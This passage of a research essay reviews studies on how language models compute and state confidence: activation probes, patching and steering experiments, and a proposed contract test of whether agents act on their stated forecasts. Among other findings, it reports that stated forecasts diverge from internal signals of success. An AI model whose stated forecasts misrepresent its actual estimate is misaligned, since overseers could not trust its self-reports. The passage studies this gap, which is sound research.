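The clearest evidence comes from models that rate answers they have already given. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B as it answered trivia questions and then stated its confidence. The model processes text in order, so its activations just after the answer cannot depend on the later request for a rating. When the researchers copied those activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Preventing the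 model from attending to the question and answer when it gave the rating had no more effect than a control. The model had evidently assessed the answer before it reached the request.

An agent that forecasts in advance has no answer to assess, but its activations can still hold information about whether it will succeed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations recorded after a model had read a question but before it wrote anything. The probes were better than the model's stated forecasts at predicting whether its answer would be correct. The probes worked on several kinds of factual question but not on mathematical word problems.

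Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, had more success with mathematics by training probes on mathematical problems. The probes predicted how hard a competition problem is for human students (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model itself would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but a linear probe predicted its successes less well, with the AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so much of the information may remain in a form that is harder to extract linearly.

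If the stated forecast were a readout of this information, the two should share a direction in the activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for an answer. Another asked only how confident the model was that it could answer correctly, so its response was a true forecast. Linear probes could predict accuracy from the first set of activations and stated confidence from the second, but the two directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Another way of calculating the directions gave weak positive similarities of up to 0.26.

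By editing activations along the confidence direction, Miao and Ungar lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18%, or raised it to 86%. In these small models, at least, the forecast comes from an internal state that researchers can find and change, but that state predicts success poorly.

A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterwards that they could submit or withdraw each answer. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In Gemma 4 31B, probes on the activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with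 an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66.

Interventions on a model's activations show that its internal confidence also influences its choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B declined to answer 66.5% of questions when researchers pushed its activations towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence.

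These results suggest another reading of the contract experiment, in which a stated forecast mainly expresses the model's readiness to attempt the task. Such a forecast would agree with the decision to accept even if the model hadn't based that decision on an estimate of its chances, and it would be too high whenever the model was too ready to try. This remains a conjecture for agents, because Kumaran studied answers to questions rather than forecasts of long tasks.

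Training can bring an agent's stated confidence closer to its actual results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents in text-based games according to how well their stated confidence matched the outcome. The agents learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but mostly did not learn to recognise which attempts at the same task would fail. They may therefore have learned more about how difficult each task is than about how to monitor their own work.

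A variation on the contracts could test whether agents act on the forecasts they state. Experimenters would ask for the forecast in one conversation and offer the contract in another, without mentioning probabilities, and would vary the penalty for failure. If success pays $1 and failure costs c dollars, an agent that cares only about average profit should accept when its chance of success is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of $1, 67% for $2 and 80% for $4. An agent that forecasts an 85% chance of success but refuses a contract with a $2 penalty is either averse to risk or acting on a lower estimate than the one it stated. Offering it the same stakes on a random draw with known odds would show how much of the refusal is due to risk aversion.
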